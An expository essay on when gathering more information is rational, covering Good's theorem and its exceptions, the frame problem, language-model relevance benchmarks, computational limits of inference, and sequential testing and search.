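A hypothetical lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. The safe ticket pays $1 million whatever the number is. The risky ticket pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on anything higher. Many people would choose the safe ticket. Before choosing, they can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, both tickets pay $1 million. If it isn't, the risky ticket has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million, and some of these people would now choose it. For them, looking first amounts to choosing the risky ticket, which they currently like less, so they have a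 reason not to look.

Suppose an agent values a gamble by taking the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If winning nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 10 and $5 million has utility 14, the safe ticket is worth 10 and the risky ticket is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 4, or about 9.84. If the agent learns that the number is 11 or lower, it values the risky ticket at (10/11)² × 14, about 11.6, and takes it. Looking therefore reduces the value of its position from 10 to 9.84. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would value the risky ticket at 10.3 from the start, so it would have no reason to refuse to look.

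The two tickets come from the Allais paradox, which involves two choices. In the other choice, the numbers above 11 pay nothing on either ticket, and most people then prefer the risky one. Ahmed and Salow show that anyone with these preferences should avoid the free information in at least one of the two choices. In their tax comparison, the agent is like a government that also cares about equality between states, and so can't simply do what is best in each.

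The usual reply is that such preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them, for example by charging a fee to withhold the information. Ahmed and Salow don't find this decisive, because hardly anyone meets a bookmaker who knows their preferences well enough to do this, and those who do can walk away. They also point out that learning a little really is risky, since true evidence can move an agent further from the truth. Expected-utility theory implies that the benefits always outweigh this risk, but a risk-averse agent doubts that they do.

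### Evidence that an agent cannot identify

Good assumed that an agent knows what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow question this with an example adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she thinks each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither.

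If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at 52, she buys the bet on odd for the same reason and also loses. She can work out in advance that she will lose 60 cents by looking, wherever the hand is.

She can't correct for this because a glance doesn't tell her exactly which three positions she has narrowed it down to. If she knew they were 52, 53 and 54, she could infer that the hand was at 53. Good's proof doesn't apply because the possible results overlap. For example, "51 to 53" and "52 to 54" are both true when the hand is at 52.

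A natural objection is that she would favour the middle position. If she gave it a probability of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, she would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but show that at a suitable price she still buys the losing bet whenever she gives each neighbour a probability above 1/4.

Unlike Good's agent, the person looking at the clock can't trust her later judgment that she was right to look. After the glance, she always expects to profit from her bet. Pettigrew, who discusses a version with four positions, notes that looking seems worthwhile if we value it by averaging what her later selves expect to gain. He thinks we should instead average what their choices would bring her according to her probabilities before the glance, which makes looking a mistake.

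Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, gives an example that doesn't depend on blurred vision. Someone about to enter a room is 99% sure that its wall is red and made of sandalwood. They give a 0.5% chance to each of two other possibilities: the wall is white sandalwood under a red light, or it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. Das assumes that a person who sees a red wall learns that it is red, while someone fooled by the light learns nothing about the colour, even though the two experiences are indistinguishable.

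If the wall is what she expects, she becomes certain. If the light is fooling her, she still smells that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume and raises her confidence to about 99.5%. If the perfume is fooling her, she still sees that the wall is red, which rules out the light and raises her confidence by the same amount. Her confidence will rise whatever the truth is. Suppose she must choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood. The payment is better now, because the bet is worth 0.99. But once she is in the room she will always prefer the bet, so she should choose before she goes in.

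She can avoid this problem by counting less as evidence. In all three cases, the wall will look red and smell of sandalwood. If she treats only that as her evidence, her confidence stays at 99% and she takes the payment. Similarly, an AI agent reading a log can record that the log contains a success message for the backup, rather than that the backup succeeded. This is a good habit, but it doesn't help with the clock, because the person there can't tell precisely how things look to her either.

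### When choosing is itself evidence

An agent's choice can be evidence about facts it cannot change. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world. On this view you should take only the closed box, because people who do so find the million 99% of the time, so the choice is worth $990,000 on average. Suppose you can first look inside the closed box for free. Once you have seen the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them, so you will take both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so looking first is worth only about $11,000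 on average. An evidential decision theorist would therefore pay up to about $979,000 to avoid looking.

Causal decision theorists evaluate an action by what it brings about. They take both boxes whether or not they look, because the money is already either in the box or not, so they have no reason to avoid looking. Pettigrew describes a more general 2024 theorem by Michael Nielsen about theories that evaluate an action by supposing that the agent performs it. Under such a theory, free information is never worth refusing if and only if the theory is of a particular causal kind.

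Evidential decision theorists will usually leave with more money than causal decision theorists, even though their refusal to look may seem to count in favour of causal decision theory. Refusing seems irrational only to someone who already thinks taking both boxes is right.

### A later self that chooses badly

An agent might also refuse free information because it doesn't trust itself to act correctly afterwards. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure whether it will update correctly can be rationally required to reject free, relevant information. In the update example, suppose the agent might confuse the two test results, installing after a flag and refusing otherwise. Confusing them would give an expected utility of −3.1 instead of 7.1, so testing first is worse than installing straight away if the probability of confusion is above about 30%. Such a high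 error rate would be unusual for one simple test, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models become less reliable when they have more to read.

A later self can also reason perfectly but have different preferences. Suppose the agent that takes over after the test assigns a faulty installation a utility of −500 instead of −50. Even if the test raises no flag, that agent will calculate an expected utility of (8.1 − 10) / 0.83, or about −2.3, for installing the update. It will therefore never install it, and not installing is worth 0 by the first agent's standards. The first agent does better by installing now, for an expected utility of 4, than by running a free test and handing over the decision.

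The best reply is for the agent to commit to a response before the information arrives. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice with a weaker principle, that a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. With the update test, the agent can choose from four rules: always install (expected utility 4), never install (0), install unless there is a flag (7.1), or install only if there is a flag (−3.1). The first two don't depend on the test, so having all four to choose from can't leave the agent worse off than having no test.

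This works without anyone learning the result. The agent can program the installer to go ahead unless the test flags the update, so its more cautious successor never gets to decide. The same approach works for the lottery, where the agent can commit to the safe ticket whatever the number is, and for the clock, if a machine that can read the hand places the bet. But the agent needs a reliable way to bind its successor, and binding would be a bad idea if the successor had good reasons for its caution.

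### When other people react

More information can hurt someone if other people know that she has it. Suppose a woman wants to sell her car. There is a 50% chance that it is in good condition, in which case it is worth $8,000 to her and $10,000 to a buyer. Otherwise it is worth $3,000 to her and $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers compete, so they pay what they think the car is worth. If they know that she doesn't know its condition, they pay $7,000, and she is happy to sell.

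A mechanic then offers her a free inspection. The buyers will know she has had it, but they can't check the result. She would rather keep a good car than sell it for $7,000, so the buyers conclude that any car she offers for sale is a bad one, and pay only $4,000. She ends up with a car worth $8,000 half the time and $4,000 in cash the other half, an average of $6,000, which is $1,000 less than she would have had without the inspection.

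If she could have the inspection secretly, she would sell a bad car for $7,000 and keep a good one, averaging $7,500. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the buyers' behaviour stays the same. The harm comes entirely from their reaction to knowing she has had the car inspected. She could also avoid that harm by letting them see the result. They would then pay $10,000 or $4,000, and her average would be $7,000 again.

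*The value of ignorance* analyses a more general economic model, in which someone can privately gather information before agreeing to a contract. When there are two possible states of the world, being able to remain ignorant gives her a strategic advantage. The model has no equilibrium (a situation in which nobody would gain by changing only their own strategy) where she is perfectly informed, even if the information is free.

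Information can also destroy insurance, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose two neighbours each have $100,000, and a flood will cost one of them $64,000. Each is equally likely to be the victim. If the utility of money is the square root of the amount in thousands of dollars, $100,000 is worth 10 and $36,000 is worth 6, so each neighbour has an expected utility of 8. If they agree to share the loss equally, each will have $68,000, which is worth about 8.25.

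Suppose two neighbours plan to sign an agreement to share the cost of flood damage, knowing that one of their houses will flood but not which one. If a free public forecast reveals which house it will be before they sign, the neighbour whose house is safe no longer has a reason to share, so the agreement falls through. Before hearing the forecast, both neighbours would have preferred not to have it. Good's proof that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation doesn't cover this case, because the forecast removes an option that was available before.

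The neighbours can solve the problem by signing the insurance agreement before they read the forecast. If the forecast gave the unlucky neighbour time to move her furniture, it might be worth more than the insurance they lost by reading it first. An AI agent that negotiates for someone should therefore consider who will know what it has found out, and whether to make an agreement before it looks at the information.

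### Better on average, when looking is free

Even when all of Good's conditions hold, true information can lead to a worse result. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks it is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors has utility 8. Going out has utility 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which gives an expected utility of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so she goes. In fact it is windy, and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had if she had learned nothing.

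The update test also makes the outcome worse more often than it makes it better. In 83% of cases it flags nothing, and the agent installs the update as it would have done anyway. In 8% it flags a faulty update and prevents a loss of 50. In the remaining 9% it flags a safe update, and the agent misses a gain of 10. The test is still worth 0.08 × 50 − 0.09 × 10 = 3.1 on average. Someone who judged it only by counting good and bad outcomes would wrongly stop using it.

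Information is free, as Ahmed and Salow explain, only if getting it requires no money or time and means missing no other opportunities. Good's theorem is therefore no reason to pay every accountant in town to check a tax return, or to read everything about a subject before writing a paper on it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can calculate its new probabilities and find the best action without effort. That is easy with one test and two possible results, but ten yes-or-no reports have 1,024 possible combinations, and the agent may need to calculate a different probability of a fault for each one. If running the update test and interpreting its result cost more than 3.1, the agent should install the update without testing it. No investigation of this update could be worth more than 5.

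## Can an agent tell what is relevant without examining everything?

When examining information takes time or other resources, an agent should ideally examine only what is relevant. To do that, it needs a way to tell what is relevant before examining it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, tells a story about three robots that fail at this in different ways.

R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along with the battery.

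Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after the robot starts to prove that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The designers' last attempt, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences, and the bomb explodes again.

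R1D1 follows a requirement to consider all information. R2D1 follows a version that seems more sensible because it covers only relevant information, but R2D1 does no better because it judges the relevance of each item separately. Better knowledge wouldn't help either robot. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon, but it still has to find that fact among all the others in time.

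### The problem in logic

Dennett calls this difficulty the frame problem. The name comes from a narrower problem that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

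A programmer can fix this by adding frame axioms, which are statements that an action doesn't change a property, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour or that painting it doesn't change its position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 of them.

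A much shorter general rule would be to assume that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises implies that a moved object keeps its colour, it will still imply this after we add that the object landed in a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions.

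These new logics had problems of their own. In a 1987 example by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. Some of the logics selected whichever story had the fewest changes. In one story, the gun stays loaded and the man dies. In another, the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the man survives. Each contains one change, so these logics couldn't rule out the second. Later systems handle such cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the narrow problem is more or less solved.

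To survive, though, R1 would need more than a compact way to write down what an action changes. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It must update its belief about where the cup is and, if a spoon was in the cup, where the spoon is. It doesn't need to reconsider the date or the colour of the teapot. A simple robot could check all its beliefs one by one, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have far more to check every time it moved its arm. In its wide sense, the frame problem is how to confine reasoning to what is relevant without first examining everything.

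### Why relevance is hard to define in advance

McDermott proposed "letting sleeping dogs lie", meaning that the robot updates only the parts of its picture of the world that it knows have changed. This saves a lot of work, but it can also make the robot lose track of the spoon. Dennett makes the same point with a late-night sandwich. If he plans to carry his plate to the table, and his model changes only what the plan mentions, the turkey is still in the kitchen according to the model, which is the mistake R1 made with the bomb.

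The robot could instead have rules about what is relevant to each task. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who noticed that such rules make matters worse in a system that reasons by deduction. The system still derives useless conclusions, and it also derives statements that they are irrelevant. R2D1 was doing this when the bomb went off.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought rules of relevance would lead to an infinite regress. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) quotes his example of a program that has to recognise two dots in a picture as eyes, which it can do only if it has already recognised a face. To recognise the face, it has to pick out the shape and the hair from the shadows. These stand out only in some broader context, such as a room where one would expect people, so the program then has to recognise the room. If every context needs a rule, and the right rule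 depends on a wider context, the program can never start.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can set limits in advance on what is relevant, because anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else. His best evidence is analogies, which use facts from one subject to solve a problem in another. For instance, Charles Darwin found a key part of his theory of natural selection in Thomas Malthus's essay on human population. A rule that restricted biologists to facts about plants and animals would have excluded that essay.

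Computers can search enormous stores of information without reading everything, but only once someone has chosen what to search for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. Before it can do so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

People can't examine everything either, so perhaps a robot should stop at some point and accept that it will sometimes miss things. Fodor objected that this doesn't tell us where to stop. Wheeler adds that if the robot chooses its cut-off to suit the situation, it first has to work out what matters in that situation, which was the original problem. If it always uses the same cut-off, we have no reason to expect the information it ignores to be irrelevant.

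Fodor is right that a cut-off needs some justification, but designers can get it from testing, without a theory of relevance. They can try several cut-offs and count how often the robot gets blown up with each. Testing can't guarantee that the robot never misses anything important, and it works only if the tests resemble the situations the robot will face. Wheeler thinks that AI researchers mostly avoided the frame problem by testing their systems in simple, closed worlds where they could list every relevant factor beforehand. A cut-off that worked well in such a world might work badly in an ordinary kitchen.

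### What language models notice

Modern AI systems learn what is relevant from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A common kind of search program converts each document into a list of numbers, and is trained to give similar lists to documents about similar things. It converts a query in the same way and returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. A language model then reads these documents, using other learned numbers to determine how much each word affects the interpretation of the others.

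This seems to avoid Dreyfus's regress, because the system doesn't look up a rule to decide which rule applies. It helps less with Fodor's worry. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder called "old reports" and searches for documents about it. The search may miss a note explaining that the payroll program loads its tax tables from "the archive drive", even if the folder is on that drive, because the agent would have to think of payroll to find the note.

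Philosophers still disagree about how much has changed. The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models have in practice overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that no framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance. That includes active inference, which explains thought and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what a brain predicts and what it senses. Both papers could be right, since a machine might usually pick out what matters without anyone being able to explain how.

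Early tests were not very demanding. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models a list of ten facts about a city, such as a broken-down car and some flowering mimosas, and asked which ones affected the route to the library. Several commercial models scored well. But a model can easily consider all ten facts, so the test leaves out most of the problem of telling what is relevant without examining everything.

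A harder test appeared on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls this a clean modern example of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is.

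A model that answers "drive" may not have thought about the car either. It might just consider driving the safer recommendation. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of almost identical questions. In one pair, the object is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, which changes what a sensible person would do. A model that understands the situation should change its answer too.

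They tested ten models on 100 such pairs. The five best missed a real constraint in at most 4% of trials, but acted on a constraint that wasn't there in 12% to 19%. Human raters made the second mistake about 10% of the time, though this somewhat understates their error rate because the same ratings helped to select the questions. The models did worst when something had to be physically present, as in the car-wash question. They got 73% of those right, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

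In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The distance shouldn't affect the answer, because the car has to be there anyway. But in all seven models they tested, the preference for driving grew with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, which at short distances often wasn't enough to make the models choose it. They treated this need as one consideration among several, when it should have settled the question.

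*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tests models without telling them the question. They receive invented letters, receipts and notes containing a hidden logic puzzle, and a rule about what to do once they solve it. Some of the documents support plausible but false conclusions. To succeed, a model must get every fact right and then take the action the rule requires. Success rates for the main models ranged from 3.6% to 80.1%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. Claude Opus 5.5 was second-best at recovering the facts, but succeeded only 22% of the time when it had to discover the question. Most models did 9 to 37 percentage points better when they knew the question.

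This is the most direct test so far of whether current models can recognise relevance unaided, but its results aren't very reliable. Eisner didn't test any people, and content filters stopped several models from answering many of the puzzles. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Without being told the question, GPT-6 Sol reportedly succeeded at least 95% of the time at every difficulty level, but only 75% of the time overall.

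### A table with a billion entries

An agent that has found the relevant facts still has to combine them. Suppose the agent looking after the computer system keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the disk is full, whether last night's backup worked and whether the update is faulty. These facts have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations, and a full joint probability table gives each one its own probability. Estimating one probability every second would take about 34 years, and each additional fact would double the size of the table.

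If all 30 facts were independent, 30 probabilities would be enough, but learning one fact would reveal nothing about the others, so there would be little point in gathering evidence. Conditional independence, where two facts become independent once the agent knows a third, is usually more useful. For example, a full disk can make a backup fail, and a failed backup can trigger an alert. If the alert depends only on the backup, checking the disk won't help the agent predict the alert once it knows that the backup failed.

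A Bayesian network represents these relationships by linking each fact to the ones that directly affect it. If the 30 facts form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before, the agent needs just 59 probabilities: one for the first fact and two for each of the others. If each fact depends directly on up to three others, the agent needs at most 240. In a chain, calculating how the first fact affects the last takes 29 easy steps, one for each link.

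The network also lets the agent rule out some irrelevant information without looking at it. An agent that wants to predict the alert and knows the backup failed doesn't need to check the disk. This partly solves R2D1's problem, but someone has to get the links right first. If R1's network had no link between moving the wagon and moving the bomb, R1 would have quickly reached the wrong conclusion.

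### When calculation is hard

Calculating exact probabilities can be very hard even in a Bayesian network with a short description. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this task is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

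His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. A puzzle might have 30 statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". In the network, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each statement is true. The network also contains one fact for each condition, recording whether the tosses meet it, and a final fact recording whether they meet all the conditions. The probability that they meet all the conditions is zero if the puzzle has no solution, and 1 in 1,073,741,824 if it has exactly one. So an agent that could always calculate this probability quickly could also quickly tell whether any such puzzle had a solution.

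Approximation is NP-hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993, so the problem remains hard even for an agent that is willing to treat a probability of one in a billion as zero. Their result holds even if the agent only wants to be sure that its estimate is off by less than 0.5. Always answering 0.5 is almost that accurate, since it can never be off by more than 0.5.

Even such a poor estimate would be powerful. Suppose the coin tosses have met all the conditions, and the agent asks for the probability that A is true. The estimate is off by less than 0.5, so if it is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero and the puzzle has a solution in which A is true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability is below 1 and there is a solution in which A is false. The agent can fix A accordingly and ask about B. After 30 questions it will have a complete solution, if there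 is one, and it can easily check whether the answer works.

Choosing what to observe can be harder still. Andreas Krause and Carlos Guestrin showed in 2009 that finding the most valuable set of observations is extremely hard, even in tree-like networks where ordinary calculations are often fast. The problem may have no fast solution even for a machine that could calculate any probability instantly. Working out the value of a single set can also be hard, because it is an average over every possible combination of results.

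An agent could simplify the problem by judging the value of each observation separately and making the most valuable one first. This can work well, but it fails for information that is useful only in combination, like the two weather reports in the umbrella example.

These results are about the worst case, so they show that no method is likely to be fast on every network. The networks an agent actually meets may be easier. Computers routinely solve large logic puzzles when they check chip designs, and an automatic solver proved that every EnigmaForge puzzle, including those with 42 variables, has exactly one solution. Krause and Guestrin found fast, optimal methods for choosing observations in chains, such as a series of measurements taken over time. In 1997 Dagum and Luby showed that approximation is efficient in networks whose conditional probabilities are not close to zero, a condition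 that networks built from logic puzzles don't meet.

An agent monitoring a system with a simple structure may be able to use all its evidence almost perfectly, so the fact that probabilistic inference is NP-hard doesn't show that AI agents can't follow a completeness requirement. But requiring them to find the best possible set of observations in every situation is probably too demanding.

### An ideal that no computer can reach

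Some ideals can't be achieved even with a faster computer. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is perhaps the most ambitious attempt to consider every theory that fits the data. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a theory, and halves a program's weight for each additional binary digit in its length. Simpler explanations therefore count for more, but none of these programs has a weight of zero. If any program generates the data, the method will eventually predict what comes next very well.

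No program can calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's method. Suppose one could, for a sequence of zeros and ones. We could then write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the digit to which the first assigns a lower probability. Solomonoff's method would eventually have to predict this sequence well, because a program generates it. But the method always assigns a lower probability to the digit that comes next, which is a contradiction.

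An agent can get closer to the ideal by running more programs for longer. It still won't know how close it is, because a program that has produced nothing so far might produce the data later. An agent built to approximate such a reasoner can therefore work toward considering every theory, but it can't be required to finish doing so before it acts.

### Having the facts but missing what follows

Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. If A implies B, such an agent never considers B less likely than A. R1 was not logically omniscient, because it knew that the bomb was on the wagon, and presumably that things on a wagon move with it, but not that the bomb would move.

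Real agents can't be logically omniscient, which would mean knowing everything that follows from what they know. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the starting position, yet nobody knows the answer. A beginner can see the whole board and still lose a queen on the next move. Someone who knows the product of two secret 300-digit prime numbers has all the information needed to find them, but an ordinary computer couldn't do it in a lifetime by any known method.

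For a real agent, another hour of calculation may therefore be worth more than another observation. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or disproving them. For example, it might assign a one in ten chance that a distant digit of pi is 7 until it has time to calculate the digit. The method is computable but far too slow to use. A practical agent also needs a way to decide how long to keep thinking.

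Language models often fail to use what they know. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that make sense only if the reader overlooks an obvious fact, such as that a slotted spoon can't carry water or that a photograph of banknotes can't pay for anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this mistake in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues had selected questions that a strong model got wrong, so these failure rates are much higher than one would expect in everyday use. Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the missing fact when asked about it outside the original task.

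Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to detect whether a hidden constraint applied. The classifiers were 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied the internal activity from a run where the prompt stated the constraint into a run where it didn't. This multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B, but made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

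This suggests that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint without using it, but the classifiers may have detected something else. The scenarios came from an older benchmark by the same group, which reports in *The Model Says Walk* that only 4 of 100 pairs it audited from that benchmark were close enough in wording to count as minimal pairs. A classifier could have learned some of the other differences between paired scenarios.

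If a model has the right fact but doesn't use it, asking it to think about what the task requires might help. Wu and colleagues report large improvements from simple prompts, and in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. But a model could also do better on such questions by assuming that a constraint always applies. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested for this by trying three prompts on four models with their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling when a constraint applied, and the gain was small. One prompt imposed a modest completeness requirement by telling models to list the conditions necessary for achieving the goal. With it, GPT-5.4 became no better at noticing real constraints and acted on imaginary ones 5 percentage points more often.

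## When does further search cost more than it is worth?

Further search isn't worth it when an agent expects to lose more from the delay and effort than to gain from a better decision. In the software-update example, a test that takes no time or effort raises expected utility by 3.1, from 4 to 7.1. Suppose instead that each test delays the installation, which lowers expected utility by 1. An agent that runs one test then has an expected utility of 7.1 − 1 = 6.1, which is still 2.1 better than installing at once. If the delay lowered expected utility by 4, the test wouldn't be worth running.

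A rule requiring ten tests would leave the agent worse off than if it ignored updates altogether. Even if the tests together caught every faulty update and never stopped a safe one, the agent would get at most 9 − 10 = −1, compared with 4 for installing at once and 0 for leaving the update alone.

Ronald Howard developed this way of valuing information in 1966. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes his subject as the economic advantage of reducing uncertainty. His method assumes that the agent knows how likely each result is and what it would do in response. Subtracting the cost, as above, also assumes that the cost and the outcomes are in the same units. This assumption can fail when the cost is money, because a $1,000 fee hurts more after a bad outcome than after a good one. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* therefore distinguishes the rise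 in expected utility from the most someone should pay for the information, and advises against relying on the former when attitudes to risk matter.

### The second test

Suppose the agent could run a second, different test whose error rates are the same as the first test's but whose errors are independent of it. Running the same test again would probably repeat the same mistake. The table gives the probability of each combination of results occurring with a safe update and with a faulty one. The last column shows how much installing contributes to expected utility, which is 10 times the first probability minus 50 times the second.

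| Results | Safe | Faulty | Installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then pass | 0.729 | 0.004 | +7.09 |
| Pass, then flag | 0.081 | 0.016 | +0.01 |
| Flag, then pass | 0.081 | 0.016 | +0.01 |
| Flag, then flag | 0.009 | 0.064 | −3.11 |

If the update passes the first test, the agent should install it whatever the second test finds, because installing is better than not installing by 0.01 even if the second test flags the update. The second test therefore costs 1 and is worth nothing.

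If the first test flags the update, the second can change the decision, because the agent should install the update if it passes the second test. But running it adds only 0.01 to the agent's expected utility. The agent would need the second test 17% of the time, at an average cost of 0.17, so this test doesn't seem worth running either.

### Why one step ahead is not far enough

That conclusion is wrong because it leaves out the option of a third test. After a flag and then a pass, the agent is almost exactly undecided, so a third test would be very useful. Suppose that after a flag the agent runs a second test, runs a third if the update passes the second, and installs only if the update passes both. A flag followed by two passes has probability 0.0729 with a safe update and 0.0032 with a faulty one. Installing in those cases adds 0.729 − 0.16, or about 0.57, to expected utility. The agent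 runs the second test 17% of the time and the third 9.7% of the time, which reduces expected utility by about 0.27. The plan therefore gains 0.30, raising expected utility from 6.1 to 6.4.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop searching too early but never searches too long, because whenever it would continue, the best policy would continue too. If the next test is worth running on its own, the agent can therefore safely run it. If it isn't, the agent should check whether several tests together would be worth running before it stops.

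They also prove that the best policy's average number of tests is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a test. For the update, perfect information is worth 5 and each test costs 1, so the best policy averages at most five tests, however good the tests are.

A particular search can still take much longer than average. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If trials use few enough resources, the agent should keep trying the second option until its successes and failures differ by two. Whenever the two counts are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again two trials later. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but a success and a failure can come in either order, and each order has probability 2/9.) The agent needs 3.6 trials on average,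 but it will still be undecided after ten trials about 1.7% of the time. A fixed limit on the number of trials would cut off some searches that were worth continuing.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Statisticians once mostly chose the number of observations before they started. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Coleman explains in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that a problem they met there led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, in which the results so far determine whether to collect more observations.

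*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test for choosing between two hypotheses. After each observation, the investigator calculates how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other. If this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one, the investigator stops and accepts the hypothesis that the results favour. Otherwise, the investigator makes another observation.

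A flag is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as probable if the update is faulty as if it is sound, so each flag multiplies the ratio by 8. Each pass multiplies it by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Suppose the agent installs the update when the ratio falls below 0.5 and rejects it when the ratio rises above 10. If the first test gives a pass, the ratio is 0.22 and the agent installs. If it gives a flag, the ratio is 8 and the agent tests again. A second flag raises the ratio to 64, so the agent rejects the update, while a pass lowers it to 1.8, so the agent runs a third test. A pass on that test gives 0.4 and the agent installs, while a flag gives 14 and the agent rejects the update. These limits produce the three-test plan.

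Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes two exact hypotheses, but a real software update might have a small fault, a serious fault or a fault that appears only on old machines, and testing might catch these at different rates. The theorem also doesn't determine where to set the limits for stopping, which depend on how bad each mistake is and how many resources each observation uses.

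### Which option to inspect next

An agent often has to choose among several options and spend time or money learning about each one, like someone visiting flats before renting. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this that he called Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. She pays to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

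Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price, the guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it at once and opening the box first with that prize to fall back on. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when her best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

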